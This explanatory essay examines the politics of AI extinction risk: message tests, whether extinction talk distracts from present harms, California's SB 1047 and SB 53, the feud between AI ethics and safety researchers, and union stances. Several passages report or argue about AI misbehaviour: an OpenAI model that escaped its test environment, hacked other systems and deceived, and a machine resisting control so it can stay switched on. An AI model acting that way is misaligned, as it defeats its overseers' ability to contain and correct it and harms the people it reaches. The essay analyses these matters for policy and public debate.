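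A message scores above zero if people choose it as the best more often than as the worst. Messages about jobs had the highest average score, messages about children also did very well, and messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well. People chose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the worst more often than as the best, and existential risk had the lowest average score. According to the paper's abstract, existential risk came last in every demographic group, but in the detailed results it came last or second to last in most groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24.

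Because participants had to choose, nobody could rate every message highly. This makes the method good for ranking messages, but the scores don't show how many people each message would persuade. For example, a jobs message might get 12% of people to sign a petition and an extinction message 10%. If nearly everyone found the jobs message slightly more compelling, the extinction message would score very badly despite persuading almost as many people.

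Warnings of catastrophe can evidently move people when they can picture it. Messages about mass death from weapons built with AI did better than three of the other themes, and appealed most to Trump voters and the oldest participants. Messages about inequality, a central concern of the AI populists, did poorly by comparison. Extinction may be a weak message more because it is abstract than because it is extreme.

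Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations: people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced. They acknowledge that they took these from work on other subjects and haven't tested them on AI. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about a nuclear attack, influenced public opinion, which the first explanation doesn't easily account for. The researchers reply that many viewers remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, real incidents involving AI could make extinction a more effective message than it was in 2025.

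Extinction also came last in a British trial described in *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a forum post by a technology founder. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. On the resulting index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and human extinction 14. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

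Jobs came first in the American test but well behind the environment in the British one. The American test had no environmental messages, so the ranking depends on what else is on the list. Social Change Lab's funders include the Climate Emergency Fund, according to its Manifund proposal, *How to mobilize people on AI risk*. That is a reason for another group to repeat the environmental result, although the lab left less room for bias by registering its plans in advance. Extinction's low ranking is better supported, because two teams found it in two countries by different methods.

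More than a quarter of the participants in the British trial signed a real petition for AI regulation, so the trial measured some behaviour as well as intentions. But that figure combines people who read about different kinds of harm, so it doesn't show how many signed after reading about extinction.

The forum post also compares PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town. PauseAI's biggest protest, in London in February 2026, drew about 300 people, while the petition collected over 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The numbers aren't comparable, since signing a petition takes a minute and attending a protest can take a day. The residents also had an easier target, because a town can refuse a data centre but can't stop a company elsewhere from building superintelligence.

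Even the successful themes may not lead to political action. In their focus groups, Trippenbach and colleagues found that people cared deeply about jobs but often saw retraining as their own responsibility. UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang showed people forecasts of when "transformative AI" would arrive, with dates ranging from 2026 to 2060. Earlier dates made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs to automation but barely changed their support for government responses such as retraining. A campaign that switched from extinction to jobs might therefore get more attention without increasing support for any particular law.

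### Does extinction distract people from present harms?

AI ethics groups have a different objection, that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A week later the *Washington Post* traced the fear to "thought experiments at the fringes of tech culture", so critics were attacking both the subject and the people who raised it.

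*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks down the objection that talk of extinction distracts from present harms. One version is true only if hype and investment have risen, talk of extinction caused the rise, and the rise took attention away from present harms. The second condition is the weakest, because ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the investment and could also have caused the talk of extinction. A version about technology executives is more plausible, because an executive who argues for self-regulation could well distract lawmakers from present harms.

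Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether talk of extinction distracts ordinary people. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain between February and June 2024. They randomly assigned people to read five news headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. The headlines were real, but ChatGPT had rewritten them in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were and how much they would matter.

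Headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of immediate harms, which should have fallen if the headlines distracted people from them, rose by 0.18 points in the first experiment. They rose less in the third, and that rise could easily have been chance.

The main evidence for distraction comes from the second experiment, in which people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 predictions across the three experiments. Even if none were true, three or four would seem confirmed by chance at the usual 5% threshold, so they adjusted their results for the number of tests. After that adjustment, the difference narrowly missed the threshold. There was no such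 difference in the third experiment, which had 4,800 participants.

The experiments are strong evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. They are weaker evidence about lasting effects, because participants answered right after reading five headlines. People who hear about extinction every week for a year could respond differently.

The experiments also can't settle Venkatasubramanian's worry about lawmakers' limited attention. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented social and environmental harms less visible. Tracking grants, hearings and enforcement staff before and after 2023 could test that claim, and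 would be more relevant to the ethics groups' complaint than another survey.

### Does it matter who gives the warning?

Focus groups come closest to testing the effect of the elite image. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes sessions in July and August 2026 where conservatives and liberals reacted to scripts about AI risk. The July script cited warnings from company heads Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which failed to convince conservatives. For August, Engagious replaced the three executives with an account of the Hugging Face incident, in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment, hacked others and engaged in deception. Most participants hadn't heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the change had a sizable persuasive effect.

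Engagious removed the executives and added a real example at the same time, so either change could explain the result. It also rewrote other parts of the script, for instance by admitting that the danger sounds like science fiction. Nobody randomly assigned the focus group participants to hear one messenger or another. The result therefore doesn't establish that the executives had been putting people off.

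Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, did assign messengers at random, though on a different subject. They gave 2,142 Americans a short text about AI's effects on the environment and attributed it either to a scientist or to a news outlet. On a scale from −100 to 100, negative texts worsened people's expectations of AI's environmental impact by 28 points when attributed to a scientist and 30 when attributed to a news outlet. Positive texts improved expectations by 20 or 21 points with either messenger. The messenger clearly affected only one of the many outcomes measured, people's interest in a fridge with AI features.

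This suggests that content usually matters more than the messenger, but scientists and journalists are both educated professionals with no obvious stake in selling AI. The result might not apply to a chief executive, whom people could suspect of advertising, or to a warehouse worker, whom they might see as someone like themselves. No published experiment appears to have compared such messengers on the risk of human extinction from AI.

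Researchers could test fairly cheaply whether the messenger matters by attributing the same warning to a chief executive, a professor, a union member or a pastor, and then offering everyone the same petition. If 25% signed for one messenger and 20% for another, about 1,100 people per messenger would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Testing all four would take fewer than half as many people as Hoes and Gilardi recruited.

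Surveys suggest that people distrust some elites and not others. When the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked Americans whom they trusted for guidance on AI safety, their answers included AI researchers at universities and nonprofits, international bodies and independent technology journalists, while a fifth said they trusted nobody. This was a campaigning group's own poll, and people don't always follow the sources they say they trust. Still, if the elite image does harm the cause, the association with AI companies probably does more harm than the association with professors.

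Most of the movement's researchers are men, yet women worry about AI at least as much as men do. This is a reason to doubt that people ignore warnings from those unlike them, though women might worry even more if the campaigners were more like them.

### Agreement comes more easily than action

The extinction argument persuades people who choose to listen to it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of 89 people who attended a Harvard University talk and discussion about AI extinction. Their median estimate of the risk from advanced AI, if its development continued unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. The change was largest among those who knew least about the subject beforehand. The audience was not typical, however. It was already very worried before the talk, as the initial median of 50% shows, and the people least open to the argument presumably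 did not attend.

An earlier study tested shorter material on a less specialised audience. *Paper summary* describes ten surveys of 50 people each in the United States and the Netherlands, using various media items about AI extinction. Depending on the item, awareness of the risk rose in 26% to 64% of participants. These figures probably overstate the effect, because some people who answer a question twice give a higher answer the second time by chance, and the study counted everyone whose answer rose without subtracting those whose answer fell.

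Support for regulation is also too broad for the elite image to have done overwhelming harm. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a poll by an advocacy group, paired most policies with the strongest objection to each and made respondents choose. Voters preferred mandatory safeguards to both a ban and no regulation, with negligible differences between the parties. The poll can't show how much higher support would be if the movement's image were different.

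Agreement like this is a weak guide to what people will do, since few voters rank AI among their top issues. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments and the American message test also predate the incidents of summer 2026 and the high levels of concern that pollsters found that September. Nobody seems to have repeated the message test since.

A message that fails to mobilise the public can still persuade lawmakers. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* says that a team of three at ControlAI, a campaign group, persuaded more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures by warning of catastrophe. A politician who agrees to a private meeting can hear the whole argument and question it, unlike someone glancing at a petition. A movement could therefore sensibly talk to legislators about extinction and to voters about jobs or children, although opponents might then accuse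 it of hiding its real aim.

### Two California bills

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill to prevent catastrophes from the most powerful AI models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, another bill on the subject by the same state senator, Scott Wiener. Comparing the two bills is the closest thing to a real-world test of whether a different coalition helps.

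Opponents of SB 1047 often attacked the people behind it. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, dismissed existential risk as an illusion promoted by a few "delusional think-tanks". The political arm of the Center for AI Safety was one of the bill's sponsors, as California calls the outside groups that help write a bill and campaign for it. Critics pointed out that the centre's director, Dan Hendrycks, had a stake in an AI security company that might profit from the bill, and he gave up the stake.

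| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice, Economic Security Project's political arm | Secure AI Project, Encode (formerly Encode Justice), Economic Security Project's California arm |
| Prominent supporters | Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Elon Musk, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the National Organization for Women | Anthropic |
| Prominent opponents | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz, the California Chamber of Commerce, Nancy Pelosi | The California Chamber of Commerce, the technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress |
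| Who had to comply | Developers of models that used more than 10²⁶ computing operations and cost over $100 million to train | Developers of models that used more than 10²⁶ operations, with the main duties only for those with revenue over $500 million |
| Main duties | Write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year, not release a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a safety plan, publish a report with each new model, report serious safety incidents |
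| Largest fines | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |
| Outcome | Vetoed on 29 September 2024 | Signed on 29 September 2025 |

The two bills had nearly the same sponsors. Encode, founded by young activists, and the Economic Security Project, which campaigns on economic inequality and corporate power, sponsored both. For SB 53, the Center for AI Safety's political arm dropped out and the Secure AI Project joined. The Secure AI Project was no further from the movement's elite, since one of its founders, Nick Beckstead, had run the FTX Future Fund. If Newsom had objected mainly to the kind of people sponsoring the first bill, he would have had the same objection to SB 53.

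SB 53's supporters weren't less elite than SB 1047's either. SB 1047 already had a union and a women's organisation behind it, and the best-known supporter that SB 53 gained was Anthropic, an AI company. Anthropic had been lukewarm about SB 1047, saying after amendments that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it endorsed SB 53 outright.

By contrast, the demands became much weaker. SB 53 has no annual audits, no shutdown requirement and no ban on releasing dangerous models. Its maximum fines are also much lower. For a model that cost $100 million in computing power, the maximum under SB 1047 would have been $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a repeat, compared with $1 million under SB 53. A company that already published safety plans had much less reason to oppose SB 53.

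Wiener made the bill more acceptable while still addressing catastrophe. SB 53 covers risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, including one in which a model evades its developer's control. A bill about AI escaping human control can therefore become law, whatever effect the talk of extinction has on public support.

Newsom's stated reasons for vetoing SB 1047 concerned the bill's content, not its backers. He wrote that a law covering only the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected to strict standards for even the most basic uses of a large model. That second objection fits his later decision to sign SB 53, which is less strict, but the first doesn't, because SB 53 also covers only the largest models. Something else must have contributed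 to the veto. It could have been the elite image, though pressure from California's technology companies is at least as likely.

The policy also had new people vouching for it. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics to recommend rules for advanced AI. One of its leaders was Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist who had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's report in June 2025 emphasised transparency, and Wiener then rewrote SB 53 to follow it. This helped Newsom politically, because he could present the bill as the result of his own experts' advice. The experts' influence also fits the trust survey and a professor's role in Idaho's bill on pretrial algorithms. An endorsement from one part of the educated elite may have helped SB 53 more than a broader social base would have.

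The elite image could still have mattered indirectly. Wiener asked for less in 2025 because he had lost in 2024. If attacks on the sponsors contributed to that loss, the image is part of the reason AI safety groups didn't get the audits and the shutdown requirement, even though a second bill passed. But both houses of the legislature had approved SB 1047 by about three to one, after months of those attacks. The image clearly didn't drive away most legislators, so any indirect effect must have been through the governor.

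In New York, the sponsors of an AI safety bill had to weaken it to get it signed, but they didn't need a new coalition. The RAISE Act, sponsored in the Assembly by Alex Bores, passed the legislature in June 2025. It would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's SB 53, removing the ban and lowering the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

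## Why did fairness researchers and AI safety researchers fall out?

Fairness researchers and AI safety researchers fell out mainly because they disagree about how likely AI is to escape human control. Someone who thinks this is very unlikely will want money and attention to go to people AI already harms. The quarrel turned bitter because the safety camp had richer backers, while two of the best-known fairness researchers had lost their jobs after criticising the technology. Even so, the two camps have supported many of the same rules.

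### The pause letter and the reply

Fairness researchers and AI safety researchers were hostile to each other before the letter that made their hostility famous. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) reports that in November 2022 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who had just begun working on safety at OpenAI, said the two communities "despise each other".

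Four months later, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. The letter warned of "loss of control of our civilization", but also of propaganda and lost jobs. It proposed new regulators, independent audits, watermarks on AI-generated material and liability for harm. It eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures.

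The letter cited a 2021 paper known as "Stochastic Parrots" as evidence that AI with "human-competitive intelligence" posed profound risks. The paper, by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, had argued nearly the opposite, that language models string likely words together without understanding them and that people mistake the result for intelligence. Gebru and Mitchell had led Google's research on AI ethics, and Google forced them out in the dispute over the paper.

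The four published a reply on 31 March. Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research* reports that they agreed with several of the letter's proposals, including watermarks, but said that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these. They objected to blaming "powerful digital minds" for harm that people and companies cause. They asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices, according to the summary in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the DAIR Institute, which Gebru founded after leaving Google. They also attacked longtermism, the view that protecting people who may live in the far future is a moral priority. Axbom's *I also urge you to read this just-published message* (2023) quotes a passage in which they associate the Future of Life Institute with a vision of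 enhanced "posthumans" colonising space.

The camps agreed on much of the letter's list of rules but not on the pause. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that a pause wouldn't affect systems already on the market, but those were the systems that worried the ethics researchers. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, which studies technology's effects on society, said the letter "distracts from the regulation and enforcement we need in the here and now" (AI Now Institute, *Elon Musk and several other technologists call for a pause*).

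The charge of hype is much less convincing now that AI systems compete with people at a wide range of skilled work and an OpenAI model has hacked outside systems in the Hugging Face incident. The point about responsibility holds up better, because a company built that model and chose how to test it.

### The TESCREAL argument

Gebru went on to develop the attack on longtermism with Émile P. Torres, a philosopher who had once been a longtermist. Their target was the pursuit of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most mental work as well as people can. They argued that seven overlapping ideologies drive it, and named the bundle TESCREAL after their initials:

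- Transhumanism, which favours using technology to enhance human beings
- Extropianism, the first organised transhumanist movement
- Singularitarianism, which expects AI to improve itself until it far surpasses people
- Cosmism, which wants to colonise and re-engineer the universe
- Rationalism, a movement to improve human reasoning
- Effective altruism
- Longtermism

*The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises Gebru and Torres's case that transhumanism was developed by twentieth-century eugenicists, who wanted to breed better human beings, and that the other TESCREAL ideologies are closely connected to it. They argue that the same people belong to several of the movements and that many share the eugenicists' preoccupation with IQ. In their account, members expect AGI to bring either paradise or extinction. Gebru and Torres call these "two sides of the same coin" because both make AGI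 seem all-important and let the companies building it present themselves as humanity's protectors.

Torres explained in Truthdig's *What’s Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* that they coined the acronym to save space. Without it, writing about Nick Bostrom, for example, meant listing his ties to nearly every movement in the bundle.

Critics reply that an idea's ancestry doesn't show whether it is true. *Against TESCREALISM* argues, by analogy, that having a eugenicist for a great-great-grandfather doesn't make someone a eugenicist. In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Brennan questions whether the label is informative at all. Critics on the left include James Hughes and Eli Sennesh, who want a left-wing futurism. They compared the TESCREAL argument to a conspiracy theory and were still making that objection in Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times* (2025).

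The movements do overlap, so "conspiracy theory" seems unfair. Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky fit several of them, and Bostrom's *Superintelligence* discusses raising human intelligence by selecting embryos. Contempt for people with low IQs would also be a good reason not to let someone decide humanity's future. But the umbrella label is a poor guide to policy, because it covers both Yudkowsky, who wants to halt the development of superintelligence, and Marc Andreessen, who wants to speed AI up. Torres says that the two schools differ mainly in how likely they think AGI is to kill everyone, but that difference matters most to a legislator. Few ordinary Americans are likely to have heard of cosmism, so the argument also can't explain why so many of them fear extinction from AI.

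Gebru and Torres have a better argument that doesn't depend on ancestry. Engineers can test a system built to find tumours on scans that doctors have already diagnosed. They can't write a comparable test for a system meant to do everything, so nobody can show that it is safe. Many AI safety researchers would agree, and some, like Gebru and Torres, conclude that companies shouldn't build it.

### Stereotypes of the two camps

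*Views on AI aren't binary* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) describes the stereotype of each camp and compares it with what people in that camp write.

| | Ethics stereotype | Safety stereotype |
|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Bias, inequality and mistreatment of workers | Human extinction |
| Root of the problem | Social | Technical |
| View of recent excitement about AI | Unjustified | Justified |
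| Developers' power over the outcome | Large, so they are responsible | Limited by competition between companies and countries |
| View of effective altruism and longtermism | Hostile | Favourable |

Fairness researchers and AI safety researchers differ over how likely AI is to escape control. Safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future generations, while fairness researchers give more weight to people who are already badly off. The two groups also come from different academic fields and have often had little contact.

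But both camps think technology companies don't take their responsibilities seriously, want stronger regulation, and fear that today's design mistakes will be hard to undo. Many people combine views from both camps, and disagreements over whether companies should publish their models don't divide people into the same two groups.

Bristow and colleagues worked from published writing and didn't survey researchers, so they can't say how many people fit either stereotype. They withheld some of their references and the names of everyone who helped them because the topic was sensitive.

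### Who is harmed, hired and funded

Part of the quarrel is about class and identity. Mitchell told Reuters, in *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, that ignoring active harms "is a privilege that some of us don't have". Bender has argued, much as Kate Crawford did in 2016, that elites worry about extinction because AI's other harms are unlikely to reach them. Ethics researchers also say that a group made up mostly of highly educated white men can't speak for humanity, however impartial it tries to be.

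Fairness researchers also have grievances about work. Bristow and colleagues report that some researchers suffered professionally for raising present harms, often at companies that now invest in preventing catastrophe. Gebru said at the Truthdig event that people who wanted to save humanity from AI had once been easy to avoid, but were now at the forefront of the field's funding, and she felt that they were "preventing me from doing my job".

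The Future of Life Institute's funding made the pause letter look worse. The Musk Foundation gave the institute about €3.5 million in 2021, more than any other listed donor, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*.

Critics have called safety researchers' concerns a fetish, a pseudo-religion and "criti-hype", which the researchers regard as insults rather than arguments. Some safety researchers have been just as dismissive, describing ethics researchers' objections as a fight over status or their causes as "pet issues".

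Häggström, a mathematician who sides mostly with the safety camp, expected to find each camp telling the other to be quiet, but concluded that such calls came overwhelmingly from the ethics camp. He writes that before blaming ethics researchers for the quarrel, one should ask whether attention to safety crowds out their work. People who already have the attention of governments and donors also have less reason to ask others to be quiet.

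Donors and universities could address many of these complaints by paying for work on bias as generously as for work on catastrophe, and by recruiting from more than a few elite universities. They could do this without anyone changing their mind about the risk of extinction, though it would leave open whether AI can escape human control.

### How likely is a catastrophe, and how much should it count?

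Häggström sets out the safety camp's case in three premises: people can build a machine far better than themselves at the skills needed to take over the world, they could do so fairly soon, and unless they take great care, the machine may have goals that conflict with human welfare. Staying switched on and acquiring resources would help the machine achieve almost any goal, so it would probably resist control. Häggström complains that ethics researchers rarely explain which premise they reject.

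Fairness researchers' best argument is about evidence. They object to putting probabilities on events that have never happened, and to comparing AI with nuclear weapons, whose effects everyone has seen. They can also point to people whom facial recognition or automated welfare decisions have already harmed.

A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, while a one-in-a-million chance amounts to 8,000. Someone who accepts the 1% estimate has good reason to make extinction a priority, even without counting future generations. Longtermism matters more at one in a million, because adding trillions of possible future people can make even a tiny risk seem overwhelming. Gebru recalls hearing that version of the argument more than ten years ago and finding it ridiculous. When ethics researchers attack longtermism, they answer the argument from tiny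 probabilities but not the argument from substantial ones.

Values matter too. Two people who agree on the probability of an AI catastrophe may still disagree about how much priority to give it if one of them thinks society should first help those it already treats unjustly.

The camps also disagree about whether they compete for attention. Safety gains at the expense of ethics if total attention is fixed, but alarm about extinction could help both by making people take all of AI's dangers more seriously. Häggström cites a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, which found that AI ethics gained attention and resources over the rest of that year after the pause letter. But ChatGPT's success could have caused that growth, and ethics might have gained even more without the letter. Häggström also cites an experiment by Friedrich in which reading about AI safety increased people's support for tackling ethical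 problems. That fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that news about extinction doesn't make people care less about present harms.

### How separately do the two camps work?

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the divide by looking at who writes papers with whom. They searched 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety keywords, such as "reward hacking", and 102 ethics keywords, such as "algorithmic bias", which left 11,831 papers. The keywords matched many irrelevant papers in a hand-labelled test set, so they had a language model judge whether each paper was mainly about safety or ethics, which reduced the total to 6,442.

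They then scored each paper from 0 (pure ethics) to 1 (pure safety) by the share of its matching keywords that came from the safety list. By this measure, 2,874 papers were pure safety, 2,959 were pure ethics and 609 were mixed. They scored each author the same way, using all of that author's papers.

To build the network, they linked any two authors who had written a paper together. They kept only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, of whom 1,233 were pure safety, 1,003 were pure ethics and 2,328 were mixed. They found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one camp. The share was 73.5% for collaborations involving a safety researcher and 68.2% for those involving an ethics researcher. (The overall figure can be higher than both because each cross-camp collaboration counts against both camps but only once in the total.)

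Chance alone would keep many collaborations within a camp. Suppose the 1,233 safety authors and 1,003 ethics authors chose partners at random from their combined total of 2,236. The probability that both members of a pair came from the same camp would be:

(1,233 ÷ 2,236)² + (1,003 ÷ 2,236)² = 0.304 + 0.201 = 0.505

So about 51% of collaborations would stay within one camp by chance, compared with the 83% that Roytburg and Miller found.

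The mixed authors complicate this comparison. Under the scoring rule, a pure safety author and a pure ethics author can't have written a paper together, because it would have to contain only safety keywords and also only ethics keywords. The cross-camp collaborations must therefore involve mixed authors, and Roytburg and Miller don't explain how they assigned those authors to camps. The chance figure would be 52% if the two camps split 60 to 40, and 38% if the mixed authors formed a third group. Authors clearly prefer their own camp in either case, but the exact size of that preference is unclear.

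Other results suggest a less complete separation. About half of the regular authors had used both vocabularies. Roytburg and Miller also counted how many pairs of authors were linked by a chain of up to five collaborations. They found such chains for 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs, fewer than the 21.5% expected by chance, but for only 15.0% of pairs within the ethics camp. Part of the distance between the camps therefore comes from ethics researchers working in small, scattered groups.

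Roytburg and Miller emphasise how few people connect the camps. The best-connected 1% of authors lay on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the camps. But when the researchers shuffled the camp labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of this concentration comes from the structure of the network and has little to do with the quarrel.

The study also can't show hostility, because specialists in any subject tend to work with each other and the study doesn't compare these two fields with another neighbouring pair. The "safety" authors also don't all fear extinction, since the study counted a paper on stopping a chatbot from producing harmful content as safety research.

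### Rules that both camps have backed

Both camps supported the European Union's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, according to *The “ethics vs safety” fight misses the real enemy*, a Transformer article by a member of the safety camp. Bristow and colleagues list open letters that united people from both camps in calling for the AI Act to cover general-purpose AI, for restrictions on non-consensual deepfakes, and for legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute joined Encode Justice, a youth group that began by campaigning against biased algorithms, to propose American laws on both "present harms and emerging threats".

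Fairness and safety researchers can support the same law but gain unequally from it. O'Sullivan notes that Biden's order mentioned civil rights and labour but placed its strongest duties on the developers of the largest models. The two groups do disagree over licensing, because ethics researchers such as Deborah Raji fear that licences would entrench the biggest companies.

Companies can exploit either side of the quarrel to resist regulation. Ethics researchers say that talk of extinction helps companies avoid rules on the products they already sell. But Transformer reports that Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, urged people to focus on "current problems" and not on "speculative future risks", a focus that would have spared Meta any rules on its future models.

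### What AI ethics groups say now

Leading ethics researchers have continued to criticise AGI as a goal. Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and 14 colleagues, including Mitchell, argue in *Stop treating `AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) that the idea of AGI makes it harder to choose useful aims for research. One of the six "traps" they describe is an illusion of consensus, in which people use the same term and wrongly assume they want the same thing. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* calls AGI "the argument to end all arguments" and says the term became central to companies' marketing.

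People can reject AGI as a goal and still take catastrophic risk seriously. Shiri Dori-Hacohen, who also co-wrote the 2025 paper, had earlier written about how existing AI could contribute to existential risk, and the pause letter cited that work. The camps may even have moved closer on what to build. In September 2025 the Future of Life Institute called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed it would be safe and the public strongly supported it. The same year, Mitchell and three colleagues argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous AI agents, because the risks to people grow as they hand over control. They reason from present systems, but a safety researcher could endorse their conclusion.

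None of the four researchers who wrote the 2023 reply seems to have publicly accepted extinction as a priority. The clearest change of mind was Torres's move in the opposite direction, from longtermist to critic. Yet Torres and Rumman Chowdhury both signed the Center for AI Safety's statement against Anthropic in November 2026. Earlier that year, the Future of Life Institute published the Pro-Human Declaration, which calls for AI that protects people's dignity and liberty. Ethics researchers can support either text without first deciding how likely extinction is.

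## Where do unions stand on AI catastrophe?

Most American unions want rules on how employers use AI, and few talk about extinction. The clearest exception is the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), whose president called in December 2026 for a pause on the most dangerous AI development. Construction unions have the strongest reason to resist a slowdown, because their members build AI data centres.

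### The AFL-CIO

The AFL-CIO is a federation of 65 unions that represent nearly 15 million workers. Delegates at its June convention adopted a position on AI in *Resolution 7* (2026). The resolution calls for stronger bargaining rights, limits on surveillance and automated management, protection for copyrighted work, and a say for workers in AI research. It describes unregulated AI as a danger to safety, privacy and democracy, but doesn't mention extinction or AI escaping human control.

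The delegates also describe the technology as unproven and often "fundamentally flawed". Workers can believe this and still fear for their jobs, because an employer can replace them with a machine that does the work badly. But a machine would have to be extremely capable to overpower humanity, so a union member who accepts the federation's description of AI has a reason to doubt the catastrophe that AI safety groups warn about.

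Union leaders use the word "existential", but usually about work. One AFL-CIO press release refers to the "existential risks that AI poses to workers", meaning the loss of jobs and rights. When the federation launched its AI programme in October 2025, the California labour leader Lorena Gonzalez went further and called unregulated AI an existential threat to "workers, the public and humanity", according to the AFL-CIO. The rest of her statement was about deregulation and harm to workers, so she probably didn't mean extinction.

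### Teachers and professors

The AFT first worked with the AI companies, setting up an academy with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to train teachers to use AI. By May 2026 its president, Randi Weingarten, wanted to keep much student use of AI out of the classroom (Sparks 2026, *Teachers’ Union’s AI Plan Seeks ‘Big Tech Tax,’ Elementary Screen Bans*). In July the union's convention adopted AFT's *Preparing for the Age of Artificial Intelligence*. Delegates asked for a tax on technology companies, no AI tools for elementary school pupils, a ban on companion chatbots for children under 16, and a right for workers to refuse unsafe systems. The many dangers they listed did not include extinction.

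Weingarten took up the subject after that summer's incidents with AI agents. In September she said that warnings of rogue AI extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. On 1 December, in *We Must Keep Humans in Control*, Weingarten (2026) called for an immediate pause on advanced systems that pose "potentially catastrophic or existential risks", until there are enforceable and independently verified safeguards. She also called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Any AI safety group could have made the same demands. She cited warnings from people who build these systems, so at least one prominent union leader found industry insiders persuasive.

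Weingarten called for a pause on her own, more than four months after the convention, so her call doesn't show that the AFT's 1.8 million members agree. She also kept the partnerships, saying she wasn't walking away from companies willing to accept binding safeguards. Arria (2026) reports in *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* that leaders of other unions who embrace AI have also met resistance from their members.

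A pause could also affect teachers' pensions. Weingarten warns that a collapse of the AI boom would threaten members' retirement savings, but a pause on the most advanced systems might itself cause investors to sell. Delay is also risky, because the companies are still borrowing and a later collapse could be larger.

The American Association of University Professors (AAUP), an AFT affiliate, has concentrated on academic work. AAUP (2025) warned of heavier workloads, job losses and threats to intellectual property. In 2026 the AAUP endorsed a national moratorium on new AI data centres, saying this would protect "local communities and humanity". Its detailed reasons were mostly about jobs, AI's unavoidable errors, water and energy use, and the power of a few corporations. Its main ally in this campaign is the union National Nurses United.

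### Actors, writers and drivers

The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, is mainly concerned with who controls a performer's voice and face. *SAG-AFTRA ‘On The Threat Of AI In The Workplace’* (2026) warns members that companies can copy their voices and images and use their work to train systems that may replace them. The union has still worked with AI safety groups, supporting California's SB 1047 and signing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) alongside the AFT, the AFL-CIO's technology institute and the Future of Life Institute.

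The Writers Guild of America has similar demands about consent and pay. Its 2023 strike won a contract that bars studios from requiring writers to use AI. Catastrophe doesn't seem to have been a major theme for either union.

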